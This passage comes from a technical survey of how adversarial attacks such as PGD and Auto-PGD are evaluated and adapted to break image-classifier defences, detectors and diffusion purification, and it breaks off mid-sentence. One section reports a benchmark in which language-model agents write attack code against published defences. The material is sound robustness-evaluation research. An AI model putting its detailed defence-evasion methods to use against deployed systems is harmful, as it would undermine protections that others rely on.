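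The practical gain is therefore speed. MALT also depends on Auto-PGD working well. On a defence such as k-winners-take-all, an evaluation without the gradient-free search would overestimate robustness. Neither Melamed and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested the MeanSparse networks that led the RobustBench leaderboards in July 2026, so the margins on those networks could differ.

### A general solver in place of projection

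PGD needs a projection after each step, and most distance measures have no simple projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaces PGD with PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems. At each iteration, the solver uses current and past gradients to build a quadratic model of the problem. It picks a direction that raises the loss or reduces any violation of the constraints, then searches along that direction for a suitable step length. The image may leave the allowed set during the run, but it must end within a small tolerance of it.

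Used directly, the solver was too slow, so Liang and colleagues made several changes:

- They combined the thousands of pixel limits into a single constraint. If two pixel values exceed their limits by 0.03 and 0.04 and the others comply, the combined violation is the Euclidean length of these excesses, 0.05.
- They capped the loss at a level that already guarantees a misclassification, such as ln 10 for cross-entropy with ten classes. Otherwise the solver kept raising the loss instead of returning to the allowed set.
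- They ran the solver briefly from ten random starts and continued only from the most promising one.

The solver can stop when the constraints hold and its estimate of the remaining slope is small, whereas Auto-PGD stops after a set number of iterations. These checks show whether the search has finished, but the search can still end at a poor local maximum.

With the margin loss, the solver and Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to similar levels. On a CIFAR-10 network under an L2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was 81.02% against the solver and 81.06% against Auto-PGD. On another network under an L-infinity limit of 0.03, it was 68.20% against the solver and 67.71% against Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy under the same L-infinity limit, the solver almost failed, leaving accuracy at 88.71%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 69.44%. The solver also took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD and did not reliably find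 more adversarial examples. Its clearest advantage is that it can handle other limits, such as those based on the L1.5 norm or on how different two images look to people.

### Combining attacks

Liang and colleagues also pooled the results of Auto-PGD and the general solver, counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded on it with either loss. In the table below, ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

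| Dataset and limit | Auto-PGD, better single loss | Auto-PGD, both losses | Auto-PGD and general solver, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 81.06% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 0.03 | 67.71% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 42.44% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity, 0.016 | 46.78% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

On ImageNet-100, adding a second loss to Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 1.58 points under both limits, while adding the much slower solver lowered it by only another 0.40 and 0.08 points. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit, the two additions helped about equally. Combining losses, whether in separate runs or by alternating them within one run, therefore adds variety with less computation. The solver's small contribution also fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, because the solver uses gradients very differently from PGD but reaches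 much the same result.

### Comparing attacks with equal budgets

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the networks, settings and budgets for their own comparisons. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some without defences.

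The benchmark's score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful perturbations that any of the tested attacks found. It is based on the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known perturbation for every image and 0% if it finds no successful perturbation within the range of ε. PGD and similar attacks work at a fixed ε, so the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which each one succeeds. Because the score covers many values of ε, it is of little use for measuring small differences between attacks at 8/255.

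Under L-infinity limits, targeted Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The best version of BIM, a method from 2016, scored 94.6% and 98.0%. No attack that came first under any norm used a fixed step size. None scored 100%, so each missed some of the smallest perturbations that other attacks found.

Results often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet under L-infinity limits, untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that the library used the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy, which may explain the gap. Under L1 limits on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and another library's version about 26%. That version made five random starts for each ε instead of one, so it ran out of passes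 before reaching smaller perturbations.

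## Fitting the attack to the defence, by hand and by program, 2020 to 2026

AutoAttack and its faster successors run the same procedure on every network, so an unusual component in a defence can make them fail. Evaluators therefore also design adaptive attacks for particular defences.

### Thirteen defences broken by hand

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from the leading machine-learning conferences. By then, designers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 with existing techniques, and most turned out to add no robustness. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

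No single attack would have broken all 13 defences. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients unstable, and removing that step broke the defence. Another was so random that it misclassified unaltered test images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake.

Attacking the k-winners-take-all defence, whose robustness AutoAttack also overestimated, required a different gradient. The network keeps only the largest values in each layer (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which values are the largest, so the output jumps. Xiao and colleagues designed it this way to make gradients useless. They reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

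Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one along a random direction. The gap stayed almost constant, jumped and levelled off again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes the slope of one such plateau and gives no information about the next, so they averaged it over a much wider region:

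g(x) ∝ Σ [ ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) + ∇ₓL(x − δ, y) ]

The sum runs over 10,000 random perturbations δ, whose entries have a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps with this averaged gradient, accuracy was 0% with standard training and 0.16% with adversarial training. The defence had therefore removed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. The attack takes two million gradients per image, too many for a general-purpose test to compute on every network.

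### Changing the loss to evade a detector

Roth and colleagues (2019) relied on a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change too much. Call the gap between the predicted class's logit and another class's logit the lead. The detector computes

lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies of it

and rejects the image if the result is too high for any class. Suppose noise lowers the lead on an ordinary image from 4 to 3.8, a difference of 0.2. PGD maximises the loss, so it might produce a lead of 20 that noise reduces to 9, a difference of 11. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary might produce a lead of 0.1 that noise turns into −3, a difference of 3.1. The detector catches both. Averaging PGD's gradient over the noise helps the attack only partly, because the lead on the image itself remains abnormally large.

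Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack needed examples with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. They picked an unaltered image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise the distance between the two images' logits:

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples in its basic version and 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging this new loss over the noise reduced detection to 0%, compared with the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues had claimed. The same averaging had done little for the original PGD attack because that attack still maximised the wrong loss. Logit matching would probably work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to steer towards those of another image.

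### Indicators of a failing attack

Adaptive attacks take skill, and an evaluator first has to notice that the current attack is failing. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common failures into automatic checks:

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute in the backward pass |
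| The loss is noisy | It changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| The attack discards a success | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Use more or larger steps |
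| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | Include every component in the attack |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, and the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails, the evaluator tries unlimited perturbations on ten images. The third failure occurred in the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks, where PGD returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

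Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences on 100 images each and repaired the attacks as the indicators suggested:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
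| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Either version of Auto-PGD could fail badly where the other succeeded. The DLR loss worked poorly against deep neural rejection because that model gives nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, so the loss's denominator is almost zero. On the JPEG defence, every attack except the repaired one targeted a copy of the model without the compression.

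PGD correctly triggered none of the indicators on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. But when Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust networks, attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation failed on at least two of the ten images for each network. They concluded that the robustness figures for all six might be unreliable. This seems too pessimistic, at least for the network of Carmon and colleagues. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered AutoAttack's estimate of that network's robustness by only 0.11 points, and a search that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well within a small ball around it.

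As with the 2019 checklist, passing these checks does not prove an evaluation sound, as Pintor and colleagues themselves warn.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test, which checks whether the attack can find an adversarial example that certainly exists. For each test image, the procedure is:

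1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation ball and at least one on its surface.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the inner points, including the original image, from the surface points without error. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
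5. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every surface point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed.
6. Run a random search with about as many queries for comparison.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and a score of at least 0.95 passes. More inner points make the test harder, and more surface points make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random search then does about as well, the result doesn't show that the attack is strong.

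A defence with a detector needs two tests, one in which the planted examples must escape the detector and one in which the attack must find examples that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but should not pass both.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, so the other two are the best evidence that the test can reveal unknown problems. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence scored 0.04 because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and reduced accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that also targeted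 the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used an attack that moved images away from the predicted class instead of the true class, which sometimes corrected a mistake the network had already made. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. Conversely, four of the later attacks that broke defences still failed the test, so stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

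### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification is meant to remove the perturbation from an image before classification. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images step by step. The defence first adds noise to the image, which must be enough to mask the perturbation without destroying the image's content. The diffusion model then restores a clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

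An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Each step is a pass through a large network, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass, which can require an impractical amount of memory. Derivatives can also vanish or explode over such a long chain. The noise changes on every run, so the attacker has to average many gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. If purification takes 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 400,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model for each image.

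Early evaluations avoided this by using BPDA with a simple substitute for the purifier. The paper that introduced DiffPure, a leading purification defence, instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate states with a numerical solver. The method is exact in theory, but solver errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim used a simpler approximation, based on the fact that the diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They backpropagated directly through this shortened process and then tested the resulting images on the full defence.

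On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this change of gradient alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84%. The next table compares attacks on three purification defences, where "direct" means backpropagation through the full or shortened process:

| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack, direct | PGD with averaging, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
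| GDMP | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |

Plain PGD with averaged gradients beat AutoAttack by 17 points on DiffPure and 26 on ADP. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the gaps were only about 2 and 6 points. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attacks purification, and saves memory by backpropagating through the purification process in segments.

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging for diffusion-based purification, and later work such as *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) follows their protocol. But their robustness figures are also only upper bounds. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had computed gradients through the diffusion process incorrectly. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

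This history is a reason for caution about newer randomised defences. In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported that a network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states had 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, with 20 draws per gradient. They compared this with a published 71.29% for DiffPure under the same protocol, but Lee and Kim's results suggest that the DiffPure figure greatly overstates its robustness. Habibi and colleagues also tested their network with PGD, transferred examples and a gradient-free attack, but their five main tests do not include an attack designed for the oscillators.

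### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work by searching through combinations of known techniques. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, is unrelated to the similarly named method of Liu and colleagues. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries smooth substitutes at every possible place in the backward pass, then tries removing individual layers, and tests each change with Auto-PGD. It uses the modified network only to make candidate images, which must then fool the original network.

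Next, the tool searches for a sequence of attacks. It chooses from eight algorithms, including FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and gradient-free methods, and sets their losses, step counts, restarts and averaging. Each attack must succeed on images that the earlier ones failed to break. The tool uses a statistical model of previous results to pick which settings to try.

To save time, the tool tests most candidates on only a few images. With 64 candidates and 100 images, for example, it would keep the best 16, test those on 200 images, keep the best four, and test those on 400 to choose one. This takes 11,200 single-image runs, whereas testing every candidate on all 400 images would take 25,600.

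On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger. Including old, weak attacks helped, because one of them evaded a detector that caught stronger ones. However, the tool can only combine techniques that people have already added to it, and Yao and colleagues accept that it cannot invent a truly new attack.

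### Language-model agents as attackers

A language model that can write and run code might do more, because it can read the defence and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench*. They started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed them down to 211 diverse defences with public code, and managed to run those from 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 cleaner implementations from a self-study course that presents the same kinds of defence as exercises.

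For each defence, the agent receives the code, optionally the paper, and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the usual limits, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The benchmark reports the average accuracy over all defences, and counts a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. Returning the images unchanged gives an average accuracy of 85.8%.

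Simply asking a model for an attack broke nothing, even with eight attempts. Letting it correct its code over 30 rounds broke at most three defences. Carlini and colleagues then had agents work in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend this to PGD. The numbers of real-world defences on which each agent completed each stage were:

| Model | Runs | Differentiable | FGSM | PGD | Average accuracy left |
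|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Even the best agent failed to get 20 of the 51 defences running in the required form, and none broke any of the 16 written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. On the 24 exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. No agent ever found the right fix for misleading gradients. The agents reduced one k-winners-take-all implementation to as little as 2% accuracy, but none made any progress against ADP, the purification defence that Lee and Kim had reduced to 33.48%.

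Even a perfect attacker would probably not break all 51 defences. The collection includes several adversarially trained networks, and the best known attacks leave some networks of this kind with more than half their clean accuracy. The success rate of 11 in 51 therefore understates the share of breakable defences that the best agent broke. These results date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

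## How close PGD comes to the true maximum: exact verification and theory

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. For an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, a verifier proves a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. So no other attack under the same limit can lower accuracy by more than a further 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. This small gap is weaker evidence about PGD alone, because on MNIST the gradient-free Square Attack usually did better than AutoAttack's versions of PGD.

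### Exact answers for small networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated the exact robust accuracy of several small networks and compared it with the accuracy under PGD. Their method works on networks built from linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(x, 0). It turns the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input x of a ReLU must lie between l and u, its output y satisfies

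y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

For example, with l = −1 and u = 2, a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal x. Linear constraints also describe the L-infinity ball, the pixel limits and the condition that a wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's logit. A solver either finds an image that meets all the constraints, which is an adversarial example, or proves that no such image exists.

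Each variable a can double the number of cases to check, so the verifier leaves out as many as it can. A ReLU needs no such variable if its input has the same sign everywhere in the ball. The verifier first bounds each ReLU's input with a fast, rough calculation, and uses a slower, more exact one only if the sign is still uncertain. It also drops any class whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of another class.

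The verifier reached a definite answer for every test image on five MNIST networks. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but the ball around it contains an adversarial example.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
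| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Fully connected, trained with PGD | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

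PGD was close to the exact figure at ε = 0.1 but nearly ten points too high at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail on an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball. A larger ε does not by itself make a given image harder to attack, and each row of the table describes a different network, trained for that ε.

These gaps come from one PGD attack. More restarts or a different loss might have closed part of them, as they did on other MNIST networks. The results therefore do not refute the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, which compares PGD only with other gradient-based attacks. But they show that a network can have many adversarial examples that an ordinary PGD test misses, even when nothing in its design hides the gradients.

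### Which networks a verifier can handle

The exact results come from small networks, mostly ones trained to be easy to verify. Such training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss on the examples an attack finds.

The training method has a large effect on verification. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, one trained for verification and the other with PGD, both for ε = 0.1. The network trained for verification had on average 121 ReLUs whose sign could change within the ball, and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The network trained with PGD had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the verifier could only place the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. The PGD estimate was 95.90%, which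 was too high by between 0.11 and 3.11 points.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and was trained for verification on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the verifier bounded its robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, while the PGD estimate was 23.48%. But this network classified only 27.07% of clean images correctly, compared with 87% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. In 2023, Liang and colleagues still described exact mixed-integer methods as practical only for small cases with restrictions on the network.

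Faster verifiers are inexact. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, so they fail to certify some images that are robust. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests on ordinary MNIST networks under L-infinity limits, the best of these methods certified less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

It is unclear how well the exact results carry over to large adversarially trained networks. When few ReLUs change sign, the network is closer to linear inside the ball, which should make PGD's gradients more reliable than on ordinary networks. PGD's error could therefore be larger on networks where more ReLUs change sign. On large CIFAR-10 networks, the best attacks of several different designs agree to within about a tenth of a point, which suggests that they miss few adversarial examples. However, attacks that all use gradients could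 miss the same ones.

### A network that encodes a hard problem

The exact computation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A short construction shows why one hidden layer is enough to make the problem this hard. The maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, asks how to divide a set of linked points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Give a network one input per point, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the output be the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all links. Two ReLUs can compute each term:

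|xᵢ − xⱼ| = max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)

The output is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every input is −1 or 1. A link between the groups then contributes 2 and a link within a group contributes 0. An attack that always found the maximum would therefore solve the maximum-cut problem.

With four points linked in a ring, the highest output is 8, at (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.4, −0.4, −0.5). The gradient there is (2, 0, 0, −2), so PGD raises the first input to 1, lowers the last to −1, and leaves the other two unchanged. It stops at an output of 4, half the maximum. A third of random starts lead to 8 and the rest lead to 4, so ten restarts have about a 98% chance of finding the maximum. On large sets of points, no practical number of restarts is known to be enough in every case.

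Such hardness results concern worst-case networks. They rule out a guarantee that PGD finds the maximum on every network, but PGD may still do well on trained networks.

### Measuring whether PGD has finished

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how far a PGD run is from finishing, called the first-order stationary condition. It is the largest further gain that the linearised loss predicts anywhere in the ball. For a current image x_k, an original image x₀ and a gradient g at x_k,

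c = ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀ(x_k − x₀)

For example, if ε = 1, the gradient is (3, −1) and the perturbation is (1, −0.5), the first term is 4 and the second is 3.5. So c is 0.5, the predicted gain from moving the perturbation's second entry to −1. The measure is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every entry with a non-zero derivative is already at the edge its derivative points to.

If the loss were concave inside the ball, c would be an upper limit on the loss that PGD missed, because a concave function never rises above its tangent plane. Without concavity, c gives no such limit. In the ring example, c is 0 where PGD stops, although the output could still double. It is also 0 when the gradient has vanished on an overconfident network, even if the attack has not moved. A low c therefore does not prove that the attack was strong, though a high c does show that it was unfinished.

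The measure worked better on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where gradients were informative. Wang and colleagues sorted the results of a 10-step PGD attack into 20 groups by their value of c, and found that groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss. When they then followed 20 images step by step, c fell steadily towards 0 for all of them, but their losses levelled off at widely different values.

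They used the measure mainly in training. Networks did best when PGD's examples were close to stationary late in training but not early on, so they had PGD stop as soon as c fell below a threshold, and lowered the threshold to zero as training went on. On the same wide CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.70%. Under PGD with a margin loss, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.27%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depends on the attack used to measure it.

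Liang and colleagues used a different check and concluded that AutoAttack often stops too early. They ran Auto-PGD and the boundary attack FAB for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet-100 images, and recorded when each attack found its best value. This was often after AutoAttack's default limit of 100 iterations. For Auto-PGD, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because longer runs keep their large steps for longer. A standard 500-iteration run can't shorten its steps until iteration 110, so a best value after iteration 100 is unsurprising.

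### Proofs that gradient steps succeed

Some theoretical work shows when gradient steps must succeed. Deng and colleagues study the path of an attack under an L2 limit in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020). One part of their argument concerns an error term D that changes with each step of size η according to

D_{s+1} ≤ (1 − γη_s) D_s + 9η_s²

where γ is a positive constant. The first term shrinks the error, while the second adds a little because the step is not infinitely small. With a fixed step size, this bound on the error never falls below 9η/γ. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/s, it goes to zero at the same rate. This agrees with the experience that attacks need to shorten their steps to settle on a maximum. The proof needs a condition that keeps the path from getting stuck near local maxima once it reaches the surface of the ball, which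 is exactly what an evaluator cannot take for granted.

Other results assume that the network's weights are random instead of placing conditions on the path. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study random ReLU networks whose layers narrow from input to output. They prove that, for most such networks, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of L2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds this perturbation.

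*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for two-layer networks with random weights. When the input is scaled to length √d, where d is its dimension, the output is typically around 1 or −1, and a gradient step of length about 1 changes the output's sign. The result holds for smooth activation functions if the width grows more slowly than exponentially with d, and for ReLU networks if the width is also sufficiently large. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks of constant depth whose layer widths are polynomially related. These networks are very close to linear in a fairly large ball around a typical input, even though their gradients can change abruptly. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation therefore has a rigorous version, at least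 for random weights.

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. If its pixel values are around 0.5, its L2 length is about 28, so the predicted perturbation has an L2 length on the order of 0.5. This happens to match the usual L2 limit, although the theorems do not specify the constants.

The proofs help explain why PGD breaks undefended networks so easily. They don't cover networks trained to resist attack, whose weights are far from random. Daniely and Schacham expect adversarial examples only when there are no restrictions on the weights or inputs. Finding one adversarial example is also easier than finding the highest loss in a ball of fixed size.

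### Danskin's theorem and adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a gradient with respect to the weights θ. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball around one image. Changing the weights can also change which perturbation δ is worst, so it is not obvious how to differentiate φ. Danskin's theorem provides a formula. If the allowed set is compact and the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, then the rate of change of φ in a direction h is

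φ′(θ; h) = max of hᵀ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ that reach the highest loss

If only one perturbation reaches the highest loss, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. One can then train by attacking the image and updating the weights as if the attacked image were ordinary data.

Mądry and colleagues went further, stating as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser should lower φ, even if several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Their proof takes h to be the gradient itself and shows that φ rises in that direction, but it does not show that φ falls in the opposite direction, as training requires.

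*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary, in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose also that both losses are linear in the weights. A step of size η against A's gradient changes the weights by (−3η, −η). The loss at A falls by 10η, but the loss at B rises by 2η, so the worst-case loss φ rises too. One quarter of A's gradient plus three quarters of B's is (0, 1), and a step against this weighted average lowers both losses.

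*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. For these losses, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches φ and never rises above it. A subgradient step can still raise φ, as the two-weight example shows, because that example is convex. This does little harm in convex problems, because sufficiently small subgradient steps still bring the parameters closer to the minimum. That guarantee does not extend to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

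Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If B's loss starts 0.01 below A's in the example, the step against A's gradient lowers φ only when η is below 0.005. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss, with similar heights, around the same image, so near-ties could be common.

PGD may also fail to find a maximiser at all. Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem then does not strictly apply, and Liang and colleagues warn that the resulting update can be misleading if the solution is far from optimal. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update still makes progress on that set. This argument relies on the same corollary, but a small enough step does lower the loss at the adversarial example PGD found.

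Wang and colleagues bound the effect of an incomplete attack on training, assuming that the loss is smooth and strongly concave in the ball. If PGD always stops with c at or below some value δ, their bound on the average squared gradient of the training objective contains a term proportional to δ, which more training cannot remove. Strong concavity implies a single peak in each ball, but Mądry and colleagues observed multiple peaks.

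In practice, adversarial training works despite the flaw in the corollary. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, raised robustness faster than PGD training did on CIFAR-10. This result is limited to early training of networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values using batch statistics). Ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers know of no theory that explains why.

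A gradient-normalising method has also misled evaluators of text classifiers. Its apparent robustness to TextFooler largely disappeared after recalibration, and Raina and colleagues traced that apparent robustness to the normalisation. Adding the same step to PGD training raised apparent accuracy from 19.92% to 58.02%, and adding it to ordinary training, which uses no attacks, raised it from 17.82% to 47.22%.

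None of this affects PGD as an attack, which does not depend on Danskin's theorem because the attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. A network trained with a poor update may be less robust than it could have been, but PGD measures its robustness in the same way.

### Whether the attack's path predicts robustness

The losses and gradients from a PGD run, as well as its final image, might reveal something about the network. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a variant of adversarial training, links c to the shape of the loss in the simple case of an image with one input. If PGD has enough steps to reach the edge but ends with c above zero, the gradient must have changed sign along the way, because a gradient of constant sign would have taken the attack to the edge and made c zero. Ending with c above zero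 after enough steps therefore indicates an uneven loss.

Durgule tested in 2026 whether such features of the path also predict robust accuracy. The study used a network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, with one version trained normally and two trained on equal parts clean and PGD loss, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts:

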